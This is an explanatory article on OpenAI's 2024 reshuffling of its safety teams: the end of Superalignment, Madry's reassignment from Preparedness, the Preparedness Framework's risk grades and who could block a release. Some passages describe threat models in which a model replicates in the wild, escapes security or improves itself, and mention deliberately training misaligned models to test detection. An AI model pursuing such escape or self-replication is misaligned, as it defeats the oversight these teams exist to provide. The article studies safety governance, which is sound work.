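# OpenAI's safety teams after Superalignment: the 2024 reorganization of Preparedness and Safety Systems

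## OpenAI's three safety teams before May 2024

OpenAI began 2024 with three safety teams: Safety Systems, Preparedness and Superalignment. It dissolved Superalignment in May. In July it moved Aleksander Madry, the head of Preparedness, to other research and put two executives in charge of his team, including Lilian Weng, who already ran Safety Systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024). OpenAI described dissolving Superalignment as a way to integrate safety work more closely with research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the some 30 people who had worked on the safety of future, more capable systems remained.

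How much those moves mattered depends on what each team did and how much authority it had, most of which OpenAI documented in 2023. The company's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models that exist at the time.

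### How OpenAI divided the work

Dave Willner led OpenAI's trust and safety division until he stepped down in July 2023. According to a report by The Information, summarized in Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with the three teams. That account is somewhat oversimplified, since Superalignment, at least, drew on researchers from an existing alignment team.

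OpenAI announced Superalignment on July 5, 2023, led jointly by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains that the usual way to align a model, training it on people's judgments of its answers, stops working once the model is so much smarter than its judges that they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a very large amount of computing power. To do this, it would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of problems inside a model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by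 the time of the announcement.

Safety Systems worked on models that people were already using. OpenAI's job posting *Software Engineer, AI Safety* describes the team's purpose as the safety, robustness and reliability of models in the real world. *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*, a Washington Post story reprinted by IBJ, gives racist bias in a model's output as an example of the problems the team worked on. Weng led the team by May 2024, when OpenAI (2024) listed the members of a new board committee on safety. In December 2022, OpenAI's *The power of continuous learning* (2022) still described Weng's job as applied AI research.

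OpenAI announced Preparedness, the last of the three teams, in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. It put Madry in charge, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had joined the company that year. The team was to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and to forecast future dangers. In December 2023 it had four people, including Madry, and planned to grow to between 15 and 20, which would make it the same size as the other two teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

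Most descriptions from the time assign current models to Safety Systems, the next ones to Preparedness, and a hypothetical superintelligence to Superalignment. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk on December 9, Madry (2023) instead sorted the teams by who does the harm. Safety Systems dealt with "bad people exploiting our [OpenAI's] systems", and Superalignment with "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness dealt with the remaining category, "bad people doing bad things with AI" in general. It was concerned with how the things a malicious person could do with AI were changing over time, and how to contain them.

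Both ways of dividing the teams' work leave overlaps. In Madry's scheme, someone who uses ChatGPT to plan an attack falls under both Safety Systems and Preparedness. Preparedness also tested whether models could copy or improve themselves without human help, which looks much more like an AI doing harm than a person doing it. The clearer distinction is that Preparedness measured dangers across the company's frontier models and was to call on Safety Systems, Superalignment and the security staff for ways to reduce them.

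### The Preparedness Framework

On December 18, 2023, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, meaning any that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many people. Under the framework, OpenAI grades each model low, medium, high or critical in four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, the ability to act and acquire resources without supervision.

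In cybersecurity, for instance, a "low" model helps attackers only with chores such as translation, and a "medium" one makes skilled attackers markedly more productive, with a doubling of their speed on key tasks as the suggested yardstick. The upper two grades carry the consequences:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carries out such an operation from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
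| CBRN | Lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or lets someone with basic training create a threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone create a known one, or does the engineering or synthesis itself |
| Persuasion | Matches a person or group able to change opinion across a country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Model autonomy | Does open-ended research tasks that are a significant step toward improving itself | Survives and replicates in the wild, escapes current security, or conducts AI research fully on its own |

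OpenAI called these thresholds "speculative" and expected to revise them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the top two grades were often very close. For example, in the CBRN category, a model that enables a student with one introductory course to create a threat is not far from one that enables anybody to do so. If that is right, a grade of "high" gives much less warning of "critical" than readers would expect from a four-step scale.

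Each model gets two grades per category, one before mitigation and one after. A mitigation is a measure that lowers a model's risk, such as training it to refuse certain requests or restricting who may use it. For the first grade, testers try to produce the worst case they can by removing the safeguards, writing prompts suited to the task, and training special versions of the model for that misuse. For the second, they run the same tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI committed to testing before, during and after training, and again whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled.

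The grade after mitigation is only as reliable as the test used to assign it. OpenAI's sample scorecard describes a hypothetical model that is as persuasive about politics as a typical human writer before mitigations, and only as persuasive as a poor article after them. Mowshowitz pointed out that if the mitigation is to refuse political requests, the model remains just as persuasive on every other subject despite its lower grade.

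Preparedness also ran a public contest to find dangers that none of the four categories covered, offering $25,000 in credits for OpenAI's services for each of the ten best entries. The contest drew hundreds of entries, and the winners included schemes for triggering a financial crisis and tampering with patients' medication. About 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, which was already one of the four categories.

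Preparedness maintains the scorecard and sends a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's leadership and the board. The SAG is an internal panel. According to Madry, its members come from product and research as well as the three safety teams. The SAG weighs the evidence, and its chair forwards each case to the leadership with a draft of what to do next. The chief executive or a designee decides, and the board may reverse that decision and order a different course. If a danger develops quickly, Preparedness can ask the SAG for an urgent review. OpenAI also promised independent audits of the scorecard, though its illustrations of the process make these conditional on finding qualified auditors.

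### A model that scores "high" in cybersecurity

Suppose Preparedness tests a newly trained model without its safeguards and finds that the model can build working attacks on well-defended systems without human help. The model's risk is then "high" before mitigation, which triggers two of the framework's rules.

OpenAI must have hardened its security by the time a model reaches "high", so that nobody can get around the safeguards by stealing the model. It said this "might require" measures such as limiting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in restricted environments. This duty depends on the model's grade before mitigation, so it applies however well the safeguards work, since a thief would have no reason to keep them.

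The other rule bars OpenAI from releasing the model until mitigations bring its grade down to "medium". For example, OpenAI could train the model to refuse to write attack code, then have Preparedness run the tests again. OpenAI also said that restricting access to trusted parties might be enough. If so, it could release a model to selected customers with its dangerous abilities intact, because the risk depends partly on who has the model. Meanwhile, OpenAI may keep developing the model, because the rules allow further development at a grade of "high" after mitigation.

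If a model reaches "critical" before mitigation, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must have safeguards ready that bring the risk down to "high" or lower before it continues development, except for work that makes the model safer. Release would still require "medium" or lower. OpenAI also required dependable evidence that the model would not begin critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. Whether a model would do so is an alignment question, which was Superalignment's field, but OpenAI did not name a team to answer it.

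OpenAI illustrated the rule with a scenario in which Preparedness discovers a better way of prompting, recalculates, and projects that a model in training will become critical in cybersecurity within six months. It asks for an urgent review, the SAG and the chief executive accept the forecast, and training stops until the safeguards are in place. Mowshowitz objected strongly to letting training resume at that point. He argued that safeguards added to a model do not make it safe to keep training one that could break into almost any computer, because nobody knows that the training process itself is safe. He wanted OpenAI to halt as soon as further work might produce a critical model, whatever mitigations it had. The framework does count forecasts, as he asked, so he disagreed mainly with what it allows after one.

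All this was hypothetical in 2023. By 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach "high" risk in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

### Who could stop a release

Preparedness could measure, forecast and recommend, but the board held the power to block high-risk developments. Some early coverage overstated the team's power, including the headline of SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023), although the article itself makes fairly clear that the board held that power. The SAG could not block anything either. OpenAI wrote that its leadership could make decisions without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The leadership also appointed the SAG's members and chair after consulting the board, and the chair had the final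 say within the group. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* confirms that the SAG was still making recommendations to the leadership under the 2025 version of the framework.

Preparedness ran the tests, but it could not block a release on its own by grading a model above "medium", the highest risk level allowed for deployment, because the grade also needed approval. The SAG's chair sent changes to the scorecard up to the leadership for decision, and in OpenAI's worked example on persuasion, the leadership has to agree that the risk is "high" before the plan goes ahead. The same people could approve changes to the framework. The rules therefore bound the company only as far as its leaders accepted the findings, and the board was the only check above them.

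Mowshowitz would have given Preparedness, the SAG, the leadership and the board a veto each. He compared the arrangement with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against flying but could not prevent it. He also granted that a board with the right to overrule is, in theory, the body that decides. In practice, that depends largely on what the directors know and whether they feel able to act. OpenAI's design was good at keeping them informed, since Preparedness's reports went to the board without the directors having to ask. Whether they would feel able to act was unclear in December 2023, because three of the four directors who had fired Altman had stepped down as part of his return and the company was still choosing new ones.

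One other body, the Deployment Safety Board, did have to approve some releases. According to an update OpenAI (2023) wrote for the British summit, it ran the board jointly with Microsoft, its main investor, and the board approved any release by either company above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. OpenAI said it would use the lessons in designing the Preparedness Framework, but the framework gives the board no decision-making role.

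The head of Preparedness never had a veto, so replacing him could not remove one. The head did control the quality of the evidence: which tests the team ran, how hard it tried to draw out a model's most dangerous capabilities, what it forecast, and how forcefully it argued in the monthly report. In a team of four, much of that must have depended on Madry himself. Poor testing could leave a dangerous model with a grade of "medium", at which none of the framework's restrictions applied.

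## Who took over alignment and Preparedness, May to November 2024

Sutskever announced in the week of May 13, 2024, that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned a couple of days later, according to Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (2024). On Friday, May 17, Leike publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. That day OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was ending Superalignment as a separate team and integrating the group across its research work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024). Superalignment was ten months into the four years OpenAI had given it.

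OpenAI told Axios that the integration had begun "weeks ago", before the two exits that most coverage treats as the cause of the dissolution. If so, OpenAI decided to break up the team while both leaders still worked there, and Leike was already losing his team when he resigned. That fits Leike's remark that he had disagreed with the leadership for quite some time, though OpenAI seems to be the only source for the earlier date.

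Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety and responsibility teams. Like OpenAI, they argued that safety work should happen throughout a company rather than in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. They had a good point about OpenAI, which had promised a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment by name. Without the team, it was much harder to tell whether the company was keeping that promise.

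Some of the Superalignment team's researchers moved to other groups, a person familiar with the matter told CNBC, and others had left in the preceding months. OpenAI named co-founder John Schulman scientific lead for its alignment work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves 'Superalignment Team,' Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* also reports that he was taking over Leike's role.

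Schulman had been co-leading post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a raw model into a usable assistant, partly by training it on people's judgments of its answers. Superalignment's founders had expected training on human judgments to fail on much smarter models. OpenAI had therefore given the long-term problem to an expert in its existing methods. His expertise was relevant, but unlike Superalignment's leaders, he did not have a separate team with its own deadline and promised share of computing power.

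### The Safety and Security Committee

On May 28, OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to advise it on critical safety and security decisions. OpenAI gave the committee 90 days to review the company's processes and safeguards, and said it had recently begun training its next frontier model. Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led the SSC. Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, joined in June. Altman's seat was awkward because, under the Preparedness Framework, he made decisions as chief executive that the board could reverse, and he was now helping to advise the board on them.

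The committee, which reported to the board, included five employees as experts: Madry (head of Preparedness), Weng (head of Safety Systems), Schulman (head of alignment science), Matt Knight (head of security) and Jakub Pachocki (the new chief scientist). By the end of the 90 days, Madry no longer ran Preparedness and Schulman had left the company.

### Madry's reassignment

OpenAI told its staff in mid-July that Madry was changing jobs, and the news broke on Tuesday, July 23. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reports that the decision came less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman about safety on July 22, which means OpenAI made it on July 16 or later. The senators' letter could hardly have caused the move unless OpenAI knew the letter was coming.

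The Information first reported Madry's reassignment in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. OpenAI's leaders had told employees that he would take a "bigger role within the research organization", doing fundamental work on reasoning. A person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new role looked far less prominent than his old one.

Altman answered on X the same day. According to Kaur and Biswas of Reuters, he wrote that Madry was working on a new and very important research project, and that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Weng were taking over Preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work". A spokesperson again spoke of a bigger role. CNBC's sources, however, confirmed that OpenAI had "removed" Madry from his post and given him a job focused on reasoning. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still work on core AI safety.

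These accounts agree on nearly all the facts. Madry stopped running Preparedness and moved to research on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The accounts differ on whether this was a promotion. OpenAI's later list of credits for o1, its first reasoning model, provides some evidence. *OpenAI o1 Contributions* names Madry twice, once among eight people in "supporting leadership" for the reasoning research and once among seven in "safety leadership".

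The first credit supports at least what Altman said about the project's importance. OpenAI released o1 in September, and reasoning was clearly a major part of its research. But the company lists "supporting leadership" separately from its executives and the seven people it credits with leading the research, so Madry's role was not obviously bigger than running a team whose reports went to the board. The second credit is consistent with OpenAI's statement that Madry kept working on safety, but it could equally reflect what he did at Preparedness before July, since work on o1 must have started well before then.

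The following spring, a former senior employee gave a much harsher view in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete. The former employee said Madry had for a time been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any real power. This is one anonymous opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with the position of Weng, who ran a larger team and sat on the same committee. Still, it suggests why some people inside OpenAI saw a loss in what the company described as a promotion. Madry may well have gained influence over research while losing his authority over the testing of catastrophic risks.

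### Who ran Preparedness after Madry

Altman named Quiñonero Candela and Weng but did not say how they would divide the job. Quiñonero Candela later described himself as the former head of Preparedness, and Obsolete dates his leadership of the team to July. Weng already ran Safety Systems, so presumably she oversaw both teams while he led Preparedness. Reuters reported that the two were taking over "in the meanwhile", which sounds temporary, but Quiñonero Candela kept the job into 2025.

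Neither of them was expected to do most of the daily work. The Information reported that Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher, would manage much of it. An earlier version of the Reuters story, by Kaur, attributes the claim to one person familiar with the matter. The claim is plausible, since a recruiting post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user leopold mentions "Tejal" as one of the team's early members, and OpenAI credits Patwardhan as one of eight safety leads for o1.

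Patwardhan's role mattered because much of the testing had probably depended on Madry. Quiñonero Candela had been a manager since 2009 and said in April 2025 that he had not contributed code for 11 years. If The Information's source was right, Patwardhan, who was much less senior than Madry, provided most of the continuity in how the team designed and ran its tests.

In August, OpenAI also hired Irina Kofman, formerly a senior director of product management for generative AI at Meta, to oversee strategic initiatives. She would report to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and focus first on preparedness and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Ex-Meta Exec to Lead Strategic Initiatives* (2024). A month after Madry's move, at least four people had some responsibility for work he had led alone.

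### Schulman's departure

Schulman announced on August 5 that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, which Leike had joined in May. Schulman had led alignment for less than three months. In a note quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024), he wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that "company leaders have been very committed to investing in this area".

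Schulman's statement contradicts Leike, who had complained in May that his team was struggling to get computing power. It deserves some weight, even though departing executives tend to be polite, because Schulman did not have to praise the company's commitment to alignment. OpenAI had until recently asked employees who left to sign agreements not to criticize it, but it had said in the spring that it would drop those terms, and Leike had shown that a senior researcher could leave and speak bluntly.

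Schulman also gave a reason for leaving that fits less well with the praise in his note. He wrote that at Anthropic he could work "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". With Sutskever, Leike and now Schulman gone, it seems that OpenAI's leaders may have been willing to pay for alignment research but had trouble that summer keeping the people who did it.

It is unclear who led alignment next. Neither CNBC's report of the exit, carried by NBC DFW, nor Silicon Republic names a successor. *OpenAI o1 Contributions* names no head of alignment. It lists seven people under safety leadership, of whom Weng, Heidecke, Quiñonero Candela, Madry and Kofman had other known jobs, leaving Alex Beutel and Mia Glaese. Glaese is the better guess because OpenAI also credits her with helping to lead the reasoning research, but this is an inference from a list of names, and she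 may have shared the work.

### The September reorganization

On September 16, OpenAI published the results of the SSC's review and turned the committee into an oversight body made up only of directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board in August, became its chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. Altman, Taylor and the staff experts stepped down, TIME reported.

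In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI wrote that the Safety and Security Committee would, along with the full board, have authority to delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns. The board could already overrule the leadership, but now a standing group of directors that excluded the chief executive would be briefed on the safety tests for every major release. The committee had already reviewed the assessment of o1.

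The change also removed the safety teams from the SSC, whose members in May had included the people who ran the tests. From September, the company's leadership would brief the committee, which would also have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. This made the SSC more independent of Altman, but it may also have made it rely more on what managers chose to tell it. How much this mattered would depend on whether the directors questioned the researchers themselves, and OpenAI did not commit to their doing so.

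OpenAI mentioned near the end of the same announcement that it had "reorganized research, safety, and policy teams" to bring them closer together. It did not say which teams had moved or who now reported to whom.

### When Preparedness joined Safety Systems

Preparedness moved into Safety Systems sometime in 2024, and OpenAI's job advertisements are the best evidence of when. An undated copy of *Research Engineer, Preparedness* at Rise Careers says the team "reports directly to our CTO". A copy of OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Preparedness* saved on November 23, 2024 is listed under "Safety Systems" and opens with a description of the Safety Systems team. The version on the job site Built In, which came down in April 2025, keeps the older account of Preparedness's mission almost word for word but does not mention the chief technology officer. A later OpenAI advertisement, *Data Scientist,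 Preparedness*, confirms that the team is part of the "Safety Systems org".

The move therefore happened by November 23. It probably came after May 28, when OpenAI still listed Madry and Weng as heads of separate teams. July is a plausible date because Weng took charge of both teams then. But in late August OpenAI had Kofman reporting to Murati on preparedness and safety, which suggests Murati was still involved in the work. The merger may have started with Weng's appointment and become formal in the September reorganization, or after Murati left later that month.

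The move put a layer of management between the team and the top of the company, although findings still followed the same route under the Preparedness Framework. It also placed the people who grade a model's remaining risk in the same organization as many of those who build its safeguards. That makes it easier to fix a weakness quickly, but it also means that a head of Safety Systems under pressure to approve a launch would be responsible for both the safeguards and the tests of whether they work.

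### Mission Alignment

Murati announced her departure on September 25. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, left at the same time, although Altman said the three had decided independently. He made Mark Chen senior vice president of research, according to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024). Altman announced a new team, Mission Alignment, the same day, with Joshua Achiam as its head.

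Superalignment did technical research on controlling AI, while Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* explains. Several later reports nonetheless connect the two teams, which had similar names. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, for instance, calls Mission Alignment "Superalignment's successor". Mission Alignment had seven employees when OpenAI closed it in early 2026.

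When OpenAI was closing the Mission Alignment team, it called the team "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission", in a statement quoted by Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. OpenAI had a motive to make the loss look small, but Platformer describes the team's purpose in much the same way, and neither outlet mentions any research on controlling models. Superalignment used "alignment" to mean a property of an AI system, whereas Mission Alignment was concerned with whether OpenAI's employees and the public understood its mission. The alignment work that Schulman took over in May is a better candidate for Superalignment's successor.

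### Weng's departure

OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in October, and Weng's last day was November 15. She wrote that after seven years she felt "ready to reset and explore something new", and that she had great confidence in the Safety Systems team, according to AI News' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*. By then she was vice president of research and safety, promoted from head of Safety Systems, her title in May. In four months, Preparedness had lost Madry and one of the two executives who replaced him.

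Johannes Heidecke, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems. The Next Web dates this to 2024 without giving a month, and Singapore Conference on AI's *Johannes Heidecke* (2025) lists him with the title in April 2025. He may have started before Weng left, if she handed over the team when she became a vice president. But OpenAI was still working on a plan to replace her when she announced her exit, so a start in November or December is somewhat more likely.

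| Function | Late May 2024 | Late November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | John Schulman | Unclear, possibly Mia Glaese |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, with Tejal Patwardhan reportedly managing much of the daily work |
| Safety Systems | Lilian Weng | Johannes Heidecke, if he had started by then |
| Safety and Security Committee | Bret Taylor (chair), with Altman and five staff experts among the members | Zico Kolter (chair), with directors only and without Altman |
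| Promoting the company's mission | No dedicated team known | Joshua Achiam (Mission Alignment) |

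## Whether OpenAI's safety capacity shrank during 2024

OpenAI almost certainly ended 2024 with less capacity for research on controlling much more capable future systems, but it probably had more for safety work on the models it was releasing. Safety capacity here means the people, computing power, testing time and authority available for safety work. It is a better measure than leadership turnover, since a company can replace everyone who runs its safety teams without doing less safety work. The evidence is thinner than the press coverage suggests, because OpenAI published few figures and most other figures come from former or anonymous employees.

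### Staff

The most widely repeated figure comes from Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. In August, he told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that the number of people working on AGI safety (ways to keep a future AGI from causing a catastrophe) had fallen from about 30 to about 16, a 47% drop. If each number is off by up to two, the drop could be anywhere from 36% to 56%.

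Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months earlier, so he was counting from outside, but the named departures support his count fairly well. His figures imply about 14 departures. Goldman lists ten people who left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, and Kokotajlo himself makes eleven. He thought people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. An OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute the count, but told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

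Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, so ending Superalignment did not end all of its research. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that about 25 people were still on the team when OpenAI dissolved it and reassigned them. If all 25 were among Kokotajlo's 30, at least nine of them had gone by August, and most of the loss came after the dissolution.

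Some people on Goldman's list may not have come from Superalignment. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) identifies Todor Markov only as a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, and it is uncertain which team he worked on. If he came from Preparedness, his exit mattered more than a single departure usually would, because that team was so small. In a court declaration, Markov called OpenAI's charter, which commits it to safety research, "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff.

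Safety Systems had more than 80 people in November, according to press reports of Weng's departure. Comparing that number with Kokotajlo's 16 doesn't show that OpenAI had plenty of safety staff, or that few of them worried about AGI, because the two numbers measure different things. Kokotajlo counted people across the company by the subject they worked on, whereas the 80 were everyone in one organization, most of whose work concerned models already in use. The two groups may also overlap, since Safety Systems had absorbed Preparedness by late November and could have taken in researchers from Superalignment.

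It makes more sense to compare Safety Systems with its own earlier size. Axios' report from December 2023 implies that the team then had between 15 and 20 people, so it had at least quadrupled in 11 months. Preparedness was too small for its absorption to explain all of that growth. Some of the growth may come from differences in who was counted as part of the team. The same Axios report implies that Superalignment had no more than 20 people, yet Kahn counted about 25 there in May. OpenAI as a whole grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 in October 2024, according to Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete. Safety Systems still seems to have grown faster than the company.

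### Computing power

When Leike resigned, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for crucial research.

Four days later, Kahn reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that Superalignment had never received anything close to the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised in 2023. OpenAI set each team's computing budget every quarter, and researchers could request additional "flex" capacity in between. The company routinely refused such requests from Superalignment's leaders. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among the executives involved in the decisions.

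Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of computing power got worse after the board fired and reinstated Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its budget. Another source disagreed, saying the problem had existed from the start. The team published an experiment in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage delayed its more ambitious ideas.

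All of these people spoke anonymously, and Kahn had no figure for what the team received. OpenAI did not answer his questions. According to Tech Brew's summary, a 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. That is consistent with what Kahn's sources said, though some of the same people may have spoken to both.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise is harder to judge, because the promise was vague. One source told Kahn that nobody explained how to calculate the promised fifth over its four-year term. It could have meant 5% in each of the four years, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three and nearly all the rest in the last. On the second reading, the share The New Yorker reported would have been on schedule. But no one seems to have told the team about such a schedule, and if OpenAI had one, it would have had little need to keep refusing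 small requests.

The first question in five senators' July 22 letter to Altman (U.S. Senate, 2024) was whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it was devoting. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that OpenAI would keep the promise, as NDTV (2024) reported. Kwon added that the company had always meant the 20% for safety efforts across OpenAI, not for one team. Altman repeated this on X the next day, writing that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither gave a figure for what OpenAI had used so far.

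The original announcement partly supports this answer. OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that Superalignment was its "chief basic research bet" but that it expected "many teams to contribute". Read strictly, this could mean that the computing power was for work on the problem by any team, not just the Superalignment team. But the announcement's subtitle introduced the new team and the 20% in one sentence, as parts of one effort. That October, in its update for the British summit, OpenAI described Superalignment's goal and leaders and then said it planned to dedicate the 20% "to this effort".

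The bigger change was in the kind of work that counted toward the pledge. In 2023, OpenAI pledged the computing power to "superintelligence alignment" and said the team's research would add to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. By August 2024, Altman was counting safety efforts of every kind, which the senators had made easier by asking about "AI safety" in general. Under that definition, OpenAI could meet the pledge largely with work it would have done anyway, such as training its next product to refuse dangerous requests.

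Altman's post also left out the pledge's cutoff date, so readers could easily have taken it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. The pledge covered a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, which becomes a smaller share of the total as OpenAI adds data centers. If its computing power had tripled since then, for example, the pledge would cover less than 7% of it.

The Superalignment team very probably got far less computing power than OpenAI had led it to expect. But this shortage came before the team was dissolved, and researchers who moved to better-supplied teams may have had more computing power afterward. OpenAI has not released the figures needed to check this.

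### Testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the launch date in advance and that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. According to three people familiar with the matter, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

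An anonymous representative of the Preparedness team gave the Post a more detailed account. The evaluations took one week, which the representative called "squeezed" but sufficient. Foreseeing the problem, the representative had agreed with Murati and other leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals, lined up human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the SAG that it would have little time to study the results. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but conceded that the launch had been stressful.

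These accounts differ less than the headlines did. Both sides agree that the schedule was too tight, but they disagree about whether the tests were good enough anyway. The Preparedness representative said the team was rethinking its whole approach to testing. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the testers had nine days, perhaps because his sources were counting more than the Preparedness evaluations, but two extra days would not change much.

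In an August 1 letter to Altman, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) overstated what OpenAI employees had admitted. He wrote that they had admitted the company "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols, but the Preparedness representative had used "skirted" in a denial: "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]."

The rushed testing happened in the spring, when Madry still ran Preparedness as a separate team, so it cannot show that the July reorganization weakened testing. If anything, it shows that having a separate team with its own head did little to protect testing from the pressure to meet a launch date. In a safety update on May 21, well before the Post's story, OpenAI (2024) said it would need to introduce more time for safety testing before major launches. Held repeated the commitment in July.

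The new leadership's first major test was o1, in September. The GPT-4o grades come from the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's public safety report on that model, and the o1 grades come from The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*.

| Category | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| CBRN | Low | Medium |
| Persuasion | Borderline medium | Medium |
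| Model autonomy | Low | Low |

OpenAI raised o1's CBRN grade because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Preparedness could evidently still find a new danger and get a higher grade approved two months after losing Madry. But OpenAI is allowed to release a model graded "medium", so the finding did not hold up the launch. How the company would react to a grade that did hold up a launch remained unclear.

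OpenAI said that non-experts could not use o1 to create biological threats, an ability that would have pointed to a grade of "high" and could have stopped the model's release. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that tests showing o1 was more useful than Google to trained experts do not establish whether it could also help a novice. If the critique is right, OpenAI's tests were strongest on help to experts, which had no consequences for release, and weakest on help to novices.

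### Authority and experience

OpenAI's directors gained formal power over releases in 2024, while the company lost many of the people best able to advise them on how to use it. According to OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could delay a launch and would approve a safety framework with defined criteria for launching a model.

By late November, Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and Weng had left and Madry had moved to other work. The effect of Murati's exit is harder to judge. Meyer writes that she often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side, which suggests that the researchers lost someone who would at least listen to them. But Kahn's sources say she was among the executives who refused Superalignment's requests for computing power.

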